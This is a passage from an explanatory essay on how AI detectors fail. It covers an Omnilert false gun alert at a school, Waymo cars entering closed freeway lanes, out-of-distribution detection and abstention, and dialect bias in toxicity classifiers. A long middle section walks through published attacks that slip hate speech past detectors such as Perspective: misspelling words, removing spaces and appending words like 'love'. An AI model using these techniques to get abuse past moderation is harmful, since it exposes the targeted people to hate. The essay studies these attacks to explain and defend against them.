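The principal had not noticed the cancellation. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the video from a text message and enlarged the image, which on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reported. Fifteen people had received the alert, but only a few were supposed to decide how to respond. The others received it for information, so a cancelled alert could still reach the police through several people.

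Officers handcuffed and searched Allen and found no gun. He later started therapy and began to avoid the benches where he had been sitting. In November 2026, he and three friends sued Omnilert, the county and several officials. Their lawyers allege that the software had reported a 90% probability of a gun (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026).

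It is not entirely clear what the software responded to. The inspector general concluded that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the bag. An Omnilert spokesperson mentioned the lighting on the bag. A teenager holding a small object near his hip is a common sight at a school, so this may have been an ordinary false positive rather than a failure on an unusual input.

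The inspector general also rejected the suspicion of Allen's family that race had played a part, because the software detects objects, not race. But a program that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, and only a comparison of false alerts between groups would show whether this one does.

*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same stream of alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 initial flags led to such a call. Some of the other flags were reasonable, since they showed replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. But staff who receive many alerts that come to nothing may start to ignore them or fail to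 notice which ones have been cancelled.

Omnilert told Fox News that its system had "operated as designed", since it had passed a possible threat to people for a decision. This fairly describes the software's role, and the people responsible for the decision made the right one. But it leaves out another part of the product, the alert design, which sends the same alarming image to many phones with a cancellation that is easy to miss.

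A detector can also miss a real gun. Matthews reports that a student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 filed a lawsuit alleging that Omnilert was running but did not detect the gunman's handgun. The student blames undisclosed limits related to camera position, lighting, distance and visibility. No court has yet ruled on these claims. Lowering the detection threshold to catch more guns in poor images would produce more false alerts like the one at Kenwood.

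### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six occasions in April 2026 on which its driverless taxis drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes where construction was under way.

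Waymo said its software may have failed to recognise the construction zones, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Only the first would be a failure to recognise an unusual scene. In the second case, the software might have detected the cones correctly but chosen the wrong lane because it ranked the dangers badly.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, which meant sending them new software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made a car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more help available from remote staff. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

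The repair did not solve the problem, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after further incidents. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes repeated entries into active work zones and a widely shared video of a car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo said that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reports that more recalls followed within days.

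In the same month, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company has an interest in that figure, but the recalls do not contradict it. Construction zones account for a small share of miles, so a fleet can do much better than human drivers on average even if it does much worse in those zones. Crash statistics also omit a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything, even if it came close to workers.

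Which of the two facts matters more depends on the decision. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a human driver for a trip across town should care mostly about the average, while a road crew should care about how the cars behave around closed lanes. California's regulator made roughly this distinction when it barred the cars from freeways but let them keep driving on city streets.

### Why an outlier can get a confident score

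A score of 90% may mean very little when the input is unfamiliar, even though people tend to read it as a sign that the system has good evidence.

With b = −2 and a weight of 3 for a certain slur, the logistic regression formula from the beginning gives a comment that contains the slur once a sum of 1 and a score of 0.73. If a linguist posts a list of historical quotations that contains the slur five times, and no other word in it has any weight, the sum is 13 and the score is 0.999998. The training data may have contained nothing like this list, but the formula still applies the pattern fitted to ordinary comments. The further an input lies in the "hateful" direction, the closer its score gets to 1, even where the developers had no examples to check the pattern against.

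Neural networks that choose among several categories usually end with a related formula called softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

Here z_k is the network's raw score for category k, and the resulting probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a network trained on cats and dogs receives a photograph of an aeroplane and computes raw scores of 8 for dog and 2 for cat. The formula gives dog a probability of 99.8%, but only relative to cat, because the network has no category for anything else.

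A score can also mislead on familiar inputs if some kinds become more or less common than they were in training. Suppose half of a gun detector's training images showed a gun, and 90% of those scoring 0.9 really contained one. A score of 0.9 was then nine times as common among images with guns as among images without. If only one image in 1,000 shows a gun where the detector is used, the odds that an image scoring 0.9 contains one are 9 × 1/999, a probability of 0.9%. It is unknown whether anything like this lay behind the alleged 90% at Kenwood, but a school's cameras record far more phones and snacks than guns.

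### Detecting outliers

Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to flag inputs that do not resemble the training data. The simplest method flags an input when the highest probability the classifier gives any class is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, after finding that networks tend to give lower probabilities to outliers and to inputs they misclassify. The method misses outliers that receive a high probability, as the aeroplane did.

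Another approach measures distance. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, h, before it computes its scores. Developers can record the average list μ for each category in the training data and the spread Σ around it, then calculate

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is squared distance, adjusted so that a deviation counts for more in directions where the training examples vary little. The method flags an input that is far from every category. But the network learned to produce numbers that separate the categories, so those numbers may leave out what makes an outlier unusual. For example, a network could tell cats from dogs by ear shape without recording whether the object has wings.

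Developers can also train a separate model to estimate how probable each input is, but such models can fail badly. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had been trained on.

More recent work suggests that these problems will not disappear as the technology matures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues argue that methods that use an ordinary classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs measure the wrong thing. Low confidence may mean only that a familiar input is ambiguous, such as a blurred picture that could show a cat or a dog, and a large distance from the training data may mean only that a familiar animal is in an odd pose. They found that larger models, more data and training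 on sample outliers did not remove this problem, although these changes can improve results on particular tests.

Outlier detection would probably have helped more in some of the four cases above than in others. In Tempe, the rapid changes of category were already a strong sign that something was wrong, and the software only needed to respond to them. The Kenwood image may not have been unusual enough to flag. A method that examines only inputs cannot detect that a platform has redefined hate speech.

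### Declining to decide

A system abstains when it declines to decide and passes the case to a person. The operator chooses a measure of certainty g(x), such as the highest probability the system assigns to any answer or the input's closeness to the training data, and a limit t. The system answers when g(x) ≥ t and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising t lowers coverage and, if g is a good measure, also lowers the error rate.

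To see what an outlier detector can achieve in the earlier example, suppose it flags 80% of the unusual inputs and mistakenly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. Suppose also that, within each group, it is equally likely to flag hard and easy inputs.

| Share of unusual inputs | Error without abstention | Inputs passed to people | Error among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.45% | 8.75% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 20% | 2.45% |

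When unusual inputs grow to a fifth of the total, abstention brings the error back down to its level before the shift. But people must then handle a fifth of the cases, more than twice as many as before. Even in the first row, over half of the cases they receive are ordinary ones that the system would nearly always have got right.

Large language models can abstain by answering that they do not know or that a question lacks necessary information. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with questions that had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem. The models tested are now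 old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. The result still shows that a model can become better at solving problems without becoming better at recognising which ones it cannot solve.

A system that abstains also needs someone ready to take over. A person can review a résumé days later, but a car traveling at 45 mph leaves little time to step in. Uber's one-second delay left the decision to an operator who did not know she had to make it. Waymo's updated software takes a more practical approach. It slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which gives both the software and remote staff more time.

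An operator can also decide in advance to keep the system out of situations it cannot handle. Engineers call the permitted conditions its operational design domain. Uber's test cars stayed off highways and out of heavy rain, and a freeway ban similarly limits where Waymo's cars can drive. Such limits need no outlier detector, but they work only if someone has thought of the right ones. Uber's rules covered speed, road type and weather, but still allowed the car onto a road where a person might cross outside a crosswalk at night.

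## How hate-speech detectors are evaded

Evasion is a deliberate change to an input that leaves its meaning clear to people but changes the system's verdict. SecurityWeek reports that guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, define it more broadly as altering an input to change a system's response, and give confusing lane markings for self-driving cars as an example. For hate speech, the definition must include the condition about meaning, because a detector is right to allow a comment once someone has deleted the insult from it.

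### Why rarity gives no protection

An outlier arrives by chance, whereas an evader searches for an input that fails. The search need not take long.

Suppose a detector catches 98% of all the ways in which someone might disguise a particular insult. A single random disguise then has a 2% chance of getting through. If disguises succeed or fail independently, a person who tries n of them finds at least one that works with probability

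1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred. Real disguises are not independent, since a detector that catches one misspelling will probably catch similar ones. But a detection rate of 98% still offers little protection against someone patient. Attempts are also cheap, because a site that hides a comment immediately lets its author know that the disguise failed.

A held-out test set barely registers this danger, because few of its comments come from people who were trying to get past a detector.

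### The first attack on Perspective

Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 with a demonstration page that scored whatever a visitor typed for toxicity. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, attacked it through that page, without access to the model or its training data. They took nine of the site's own example comments, most of them insults about people's political views, and misspelled the insulting words or put dots or spaces inside them. The scores, which had ranged from 79% to 91%, fell to between 2% and 20%. Swapping two letters in "stupid" lowered the score for "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%.

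The researchers also reversed the meaning of the original comments by inserting "not". "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, and none of the nine negated comments scored below 65%. Perspective failed both conditions for understanding a task in the practical sense defined earlier, because its score fell sharply when the meaning stayed the same and hardly changed when the meaning was reversed.

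A change that disguised a word in one comment usually disguised it in others too. Hosseini and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could collect such changes in a dictionary. Other people could then use the dictionary instead of searching for changes themselves.

Google evidently improved the service. When Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the same changes in 2018, the nine comments scored between 0.38 and 0.94. Aalto University's *Hate speech-detecting AIs are fools for ‘love’* reported that Perspective had become resilient to simple typos, and the three comments whose changes were wholly or mainly misspellings did still score above 0.8. The other six, which had dots or spaces inside words, scored between 0.38 and 0.79. A news site using the Coral plugin's default threshold of 0.8 would have published all six.

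### Seven detectors and three kinds of change

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven detectors from four research papers to find out whether the problem went beyond Perspective. Two used character sequences as features, and five used words.

Six of the seven detectors sorted comments into just two categories, and all six showed the drop in performance on other datasets described earlier. Their F1 scores were 0.70 to 0.86 on their own datasets but 0.11 to 0.51 on the others. Most also misclassified offensive tweets as hateful. The researchers tested five of them on tweets that were offensive but not hateful, and four passed only 23% to 40% of these, when flipping a coin would have passed half.

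Perspective had a similar weakness. Adding a swear word before "great" in "You are great" raised its score from 0.03 to 0.82, and the same change raised "Food is amazing" from 0.02 to 0.68. Perspective was built to detect rudeness, not hatred, so some increase is reasonable, but few people would leave a discussion over a compliment that contains a swear word. This sensitivity to single words may also let someone get an insult under a threshold by hiding or outweighing one word.

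The researchers then altered the hateful comments in each test set automatically. They assumed an attacker who controls the text but cannot see inside the detector, and they tried two versions of each of three kinds of change:

- They changed words, by swapping two letters or by replacing letters with similar-looking numbers.
- They changed the boundaries between words, by adding spaces inside words or removing all the spaces.
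- They left the comment as it was and added 10 to 50 harmless words at the end. These were either common English words or words that were frequent in the harmless part of the training data.

The table gives F1 scores for the hateful category for two of the detectors. The character-based one is a logistic regression classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. The word-based one is an LSTM (a neural network that reads words in order) trained on tweets. "Retrained" means the researchers had added altered comments of the same kind to the training data.

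| Change | Character-based | Character-based, retrained | Word-based | Word-based, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Letters replaced by numbers | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Typical harmless words added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

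A word-based detector treats a misspelled slur as an unknown word and can't distinguish it from a rare place name, but people have much less trouble recognizing it. The researchers preferred to swap letters near the middle of a word, because psychologists had found that jumbling letters there interferes least with reading. Character-based detectors were less affected, because many of the word's letter sequences stay the same.

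Removing the spaces turned the whole comment into one unknown word. None of the five word-based detectors treated an unknown word as a sign of hate, so their F1 scores all fell to 0.01 or less. The character-based detectors lost only the character sequences that include a space, but these show where words begin and end, and losing them lowered the scores by about 0.2.

The added words left every hostile word in place but gave the detector evidence for the harmless category. Adding words was the only kind of change that hurt character-based detectors about as much as word-based ones. Only one detector, which used three categories instead of two, was almost unaffected. Most of its training tweets were offensive but not hateful, and Gröndahl and colleagues think that common English words did little to make a hateful tweet look merely offensive.

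Finally, the researchers combined the two most effective changes, removing all the spaces and adding the word "love". In Aalto University's example, "I hate you" becomes "Ihateyou love". The five word-based detectors dropped to 0.00–0.01, and the two character-based ones dropped from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Perspective's scores for the nine comments that Hosseini and colleagues had used fell from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37. Perspective described any score below 0.40 as "unlikely to be considered toxic".

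The study involved no human subjects, so its claim that people can still read the altered comments rests on earlier reading research and the researchers' own judgement. That judgement is easy to accept for a short sentence without spaces but harder to accept for a long one. The seven detectors were research models, and nobody had shown that a large platform relied on them. Websites did use Perspective, but the study tested it on only nine comments, enough to show that the attack could work but not how often it would.

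### Why a friendly word can cancel a hostile one

The logistic regression formula shows how one word can have so much influence. Suppose a detector has a constant of −1, a weight of 3 for "clown", a weight of −3 for "love" and a weight of zero for every other word.

| Comment | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| You are a clown | −1 + 3 = 2 | 0.88 |
| You are a clown love | −1 + 3 − 3 = −1 | 0.27 |
| I love the clown at the circus | −1 + 3 − 3 = −1 | 0.27 |
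| I love the circus | −1 − 3 = −4 | 0.02 |

Training would give "love" a negative weight because of comments like the third. Harmless comments sometimes contain a suspicious word, and a friendly word nearby is often good evidence that the writer meant no harm. But "love" lowers the second comment's sum by the same amount, even though that comment is an insult. Because the two sums are identical, no threshold can separate the insult from the remark about the circus.

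Adding words that are only slightly friendly also works if there are enough of them. If each one has a weight of only −0.1, more than 20 of them will bring the first comment's sum from 2 to below zero, and so its score below 0.5. This is why a few dozen common English words could have the same effect as one well-chosen word.

Readers do not add up the meanings of words in this way. Someone who sees "love" after an insult still reads the insult as an insult. A word like "not" can cancel another word, but only when it applies to that word. The "not" in "You are not a clown" withdraws the insult, but the "not" in "You are a clown, and I am not sorry" leaves it in place. A fixed weight for "not" would lower the scores of both sentences equally.

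Gröndahl and colleagues describe the problem as confusing the prevalence of hateful content with its presence. A comment is hateful if any part of it is hateful, and adding harmless text does not change that. An ordinary classifier, however, weighs all the text together and treats the hateful and harmless categories symmetrically.

They suggest looking only for signs of hate, perhaps by returning to lists of keywords. In the example, the detector could use the highest weight in the comment instead of the sum. "You are a clown love" would then score 0.88 again, but so would "I love the clown at the circus". Such a detector resists added words, but it also ignores the words that kept innocent comments from scoring high. A better detector would have to work out which words belong together, which is much harder than finding individual words.

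### What the defences left open

A spell-checker can correct misspelled words before the detector reads them. In the 2018 study, this raised the word-based LSTM's score against swapped letters from 0.40 to 0.67, close to its original 0.70. But another word-based detector improved only from 0.23 to 0.43, well below its original 0.69. Hosseini and colleagues warned that spell-checking may also cause more false alarms. Spell-checking also doesn't help against added words, because they are already spelled correctly.

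Adversarial training means adding altered examples to the training data with their original labels. As the table shows, it worked well against numbers in place of letters, because the researchers always replaced a given letter with the same number and the detector could learn each new spelling. It also worked well against added words for most detectors. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that an attacker can in principle make any text classifier give a particular verdict by adding enough text. Their own results suggest this is too pessimistic in practice, at least for additions of up to 50 words. The LSTM's score had fallen to 0.15, and retraining raised it to 0.69.

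Retraining could not protect word-based detectors against missing spaces. A comment with its spaces removed becomes a single new word, and learning that word helps only if someone posts exactly the same comment again. Added spaces are also hard to train against, because they create more variants than any training set can contain. A five-letter word can be split in four places, so a comment of ten such words has 4¹⁰, or about a million, versions with every word split once.

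Another weakness of the encouraging results is that the researchers tested each retrained detector on the same kind of change they had added to its training data. An attacker can choose a different kind, as KataGo's opponents did with each new ring of stones. Hosseini and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could train a detector on every variant of every abusive word.

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained hate-speech detectors on comments written to trick them. Twenty trained annotators wrote the comments over four rounds, and the researchers trained a new detector after each round. In the last three rounds, half of the new examples were minimal edits that reversed the correct label, for instance by changing the target of an abusive sentence from an ethnic group to the local council. A detector cannot label both versions correctly by reacting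 to the abusive words alone. The project produced about 41,000 examples. Accuracy on HateCheck, the suite of constructed cases, rose from 60% after the first round to 95% after the fourth, and annotators found the later detectors harder to trick.

This is better evidence than a test on the same automatic change, since the annotators could respond to each new detector. But in the second round, the detector did well when every annotator's work appeared in both the training and the test data, and much worse on examples from annotators it had not seen before, because it had partly learned how particular people write. The researchers then made sure that about half of each test set came from new annotators. Real attackers are also people whose writing the detector has not seen, and there are far more than 20 of them.

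Success on constructed cases also did not guarantee success on ordinary comments. When Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested a detector from Vidgen's project in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, its F1 on the Measuring Hate Speech collection was only 0.55. Disagreement over the labels probably explains part of the low score, as it did for GPT-6 Sol.

Gröndahl and colleagues considered character features the most effective protection against the changes they tried. Developers of a character-based detector can also remove all spaces from every comment, in training and in use, so that adding or removing spaces has no effect. This lowered the F1 scores of the detectors in the study by at most 0.03. The detectors were still vulnerable to added words.

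Google chose a similar design when it rebuilt Perspective. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a model that reads text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, and learns how to group them. It has no fixed vocabulary and therefore no unknown words. They tested it on English comments, replacing a growing share of the letters with symbols that people can still read. All the models got worse as the share increased, but the new one outperformed the others at every level. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters replaced, it recovered its full performance on disguised text, while a model that divides text into fixed pieces of words recovered most of its performance.

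That last result again comes from training and testing on the same disguise. Google introduced the new model in December 2021 for ten additional languages and kept English on the existing system for the time being. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, built a new set of adversarial test sentences after the update and still found what they called "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language.

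More recent neural networks can be fragile even when nobody attacks them. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) reports that randomly deleting 15% of the characters in a sample of 3,000 tweets lowered a standard detector's F1 score from about 97% to 76%. An improved version lost almost 19 points. Human readers would also struggle with some of the altered tweets, so not all of this drop is brittleness.

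A site can also defend itself without improving how its filter classifies text. Hosseini and colleagues proposed temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the filter, which slows their search for a disguise that works. Gröndahl and colleagues suggested paying more attention to how users behave, because rewording a comment does not change its author's history. An outlier detector could help with some disguises. It could flag a comment that consists of a single 60-letter word for a person to review, but it would probably miss an insult followed by 30 common words, because nothing in that comment is unfamiliar.

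### Moderation after Perspective

Much of this research depended on Perspective, which closes on 31 December 2026. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind. It is not offering users direct help with moving to another service.

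The closure also makes the history of evasion harder to check. Google retrained Perspective without giving outsiders access to earlier versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a widely used collection of text prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way. Anyone who compares the attacks of 2017 and 2018 is therefore comparing two systems without knowing exactly what changed between them. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will help with some questions but cannot show how Perspective would have scored new variations of those texts.

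Some of the alternatives have the same weakness. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but developers usually request the model by a general name, and the company can change which model that name refers to.

Large platforms are giving moderation to language models. In a report quoted by WYSU (2025), Meta said such models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools being tested were built on large language models. By June they had replaced half of all requests for human review, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to have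 AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

Language models should cope much better with the tricks of 2018, because they were trained on enormous amounts of misspelled and badly spaced text and can use the relationships between words in a sentence. Meta says its new systems can adapt to slang, emoji and fast-changing code words. It wants to use them especially where offenders constantly change tactics, as in scams and drug sales. heise online reports that in Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Some employees complained that the company was moving too fast, that the models had blocked harmless posts, and that Meta lacked good measures of their performance. Meta rejects this criticism.

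Even if Meta's figures are right, they describe average performance and do not settle how well the models resist evasion.

*HateBench* (2025) tested detectors against attacks in which software automatically altered hateful posts written by language models. Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, starting with 120 posts that all the targeted detectors were supposed to have caught. They confirmed the main result, that most attacks succeed. They also found that *HateBench* had selected posts for OpenAI's older moderation model with one threshold and measured the attacks with a higher one. Six of the 120 posts therefore counted as successful attacks before the software had altered them. On a fresh sample, success rates were about six percentage points lower.

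Attacks on the newer OpenAI moderation model in the replication succeeded only about five percentage points less often than attacks on the old one. Even the least effective attack got 67% of the posts in the fresh sample past the newer model. A small check by hand suggested that about 80% of those posts were still as hateful as the originals, and therefore that just over half of the sample got through with its meaning intact.

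The average may understate the improvement, because some alterations changed the words for the targeted group. The altered text might no longer be hate speech, in which case the detector was right to pass it. When Becker and colleagues did not allow such alterations, the success rate fell by 13 points between the old model and the new one. The new model dates from September 2024, so the experiment does not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

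The attacks required little effort. Most needed more than 100 queries per post, but Perspective's free service allowed one query a second, so 100 queries took less than two minutes. Hateful text is also easy to produce in bulk. The newer OpenAI models in the replication wrote none, but a freely downloadable model from the French company Mistral wrote hateful text in 1,253 of 1,836 attempts.

More recent general-purpose models can also be evaded. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that after repeated rewording, an average of 80% of harmful posts got past seven leading models while remaining recognisably harmful. The posts were in Chinese, and abuse was one of five categories.

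Most people who post abuse do not first test many ways to evade the filter, so a language model can remove more abuse than earlier detectors did and still fail against an organised campaign. How much a campaign achieves depends partly on how long a successful disguise keeps working, and editing a written policy may stop a disguise sooner than retraining a classifier.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how quickly Meta closes such gaps. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* as co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. They welcomed the possible benefits of Meta's new systems but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

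## Ordinary speech flagged and real abuse missed

A hate-speech detector can also fail people who have never tried to fool it. It may hide a harmless comment because the writer mentions being gay, or leave up a threat because it is in a language the detector handles badly. A good overall average can hide such failures, so researchers look for them by measuring subgroup error, the error rate within one group of people or inputs.

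### Identity words treated as signs of abuse

Early versions of a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

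About 9.6% of the comments were toxic, so the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was roughly

9.6% × 3% / 0.5% = 58%

The same calculation gives 11% for "black", barely above the average. A detector that uses "gay" as a shortcut, raising the score of every comment that contains it, will therefore do well on a held-out test from the same source. This would be true even if every label were correct.

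Dixon and colleagues measured the effect with 77,000 artificial sentences. They inserted identity terms into harmless templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and into toxic ones, such as "I hate all [term]". Then they compared the false positive rate for each term t with the overall rate and added up the differences:

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

A detector that treats all terms alike scores zero. To lower their detector's score, the researchers added to its training data 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. The score fell by 29%, whereas adding the same number of random passages raised it by 5%. The detector's AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. However, the repair left most of the difference in place, and it helps only with words that someone has thought to put on the list.

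### African American English

A comment can also get a high toxicity score without mentioning any group. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English, which many African Americans and some other people speak, the two sentences mean the same thing and the second is not rude.

For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained one classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets and another on about 100,000. Neither set included the writers' race, so the researchers used a program that estimates dialect from word choice. Its developers had built it from 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on who lived in those places.

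The first classifier wrongly labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users. The second wrongly labelled 26% of the African American English tweets and 4.5% of the white-aligned ones as abusive. The reverse mistake was more common for white-aligned English. The first classifier failed to flag 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that people had labelled hateful or offensive, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

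Sap and colleagues then ran both classifiers on 56 million other tweets. Those in African American English were more than twice as likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive". In another set of tweets, from 4,132 users who had stated their race in a survey, those by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive. This smaller ratio is probably the better measure of how the classifiers treat Black people, because it does not depend on guessing race from words.

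Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, looked for the same pattern in five datasets. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each dataset and ran it on samples of tweets. The samples came from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language the dialect program linked to Black Americans and 14.5 million by users whose language it linked to white Americans. The table gives the share of tweets each classifier put in one of its negative categories.

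| Labelled tweets | Who labelled them | Category | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,849 | Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| 6,909 | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 24,783 | Crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 20,360 | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| 91,951 | Crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The largest ratio came from a dataset that Davidson and Weber themselves helped create. Choosing feminist and anti-racist activists as labellers did not remove the gap.

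These figures do not show how many tweets were misclassified, because nobody had labelled the tweets being compared. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in what people wrote. To check this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with a variant of the n-word that many African Americans use casually, most gaps shrank, and one classifier classified the white-aligned tweets as hateful more often (65% against 58%). Among tweets with a common sexist insult, another classifier classified the black-aligned ones as hateful 2.7 times as often. Vocabulary therefore explains only part of the pattern.

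The two studies agree closely, but they are not independent confirmations. Both used the same dialect program, and the two collections that Sap and colleagues used are among Davidson's five.

### Bias in the labels and bias the model adds

A classifier might flag harmless tweets because it reproduces people's mistakes or makes new ones. To study people's mistakes, Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. A second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the researchers asked a third to consider the writer's likely race.

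When workers saw only the text of a tweet in African American English, they judged 42.5% of the time that it could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they considered race. Workers were offended themselves 26.9% of the time when they saw only the text and 18.0% when they considered race, but knowing the dialect made no significant difference.

So the label depends partly on what the labeller knows about the writer, and labellers for most datasets see only the text. The experiment does not establish which label is right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. But people who know how a phrase is normally used can usually judge it better.

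Biased labels also distort the measurement of bias. Suppose labellers see 1,000 harmless comments in a dialect and wrongly mark 300 of them offensive. A classifier copies those 300 mistakes and also flags 70 of the other 700. Its false positive rate is 70/700, or 10%, when measured against the labels, but its true rate is 370/1,000, or 37%. A classifier that copied the labels perfectly would have a measured rate of 0% and a true rate of 30%.

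The way researchers collect tweets can make this worse. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) found that 97% of the African American English tweets in the smaller collection's test set were labeled toxic, compared with 71% in the larger one. Researchers had built the smaller collection by searching for words from a hate speech list, some of which are common in African American English. With so many tweets labeled toxic, Xia and colleagues had only 49 left for measuring false positives. The 46% false positive rate that Sap and colleagues reported for this collection is probably based on about as few tweets, so their 26% for the larger collection is more reliable.

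Xia and colleagues tried to fix the model without changing the labels. They trained it to detect abuse while making it hard for a second network to recognise the dialect from the model's internal numbers. On the larger collection, this lowered the rate at which the model wrongly called tweets in African American English abusive from 20.9% to 17.7%. On the smaller one, the rate at which it wrongly called them offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, a difference of only about two tweets out of 49.

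Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, changed the labels instead. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the rewritten tweet non-toxic, they relabelled the original as non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

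| Training method | Harmless tweets in African American English flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Only the third of examples hardest for the model | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

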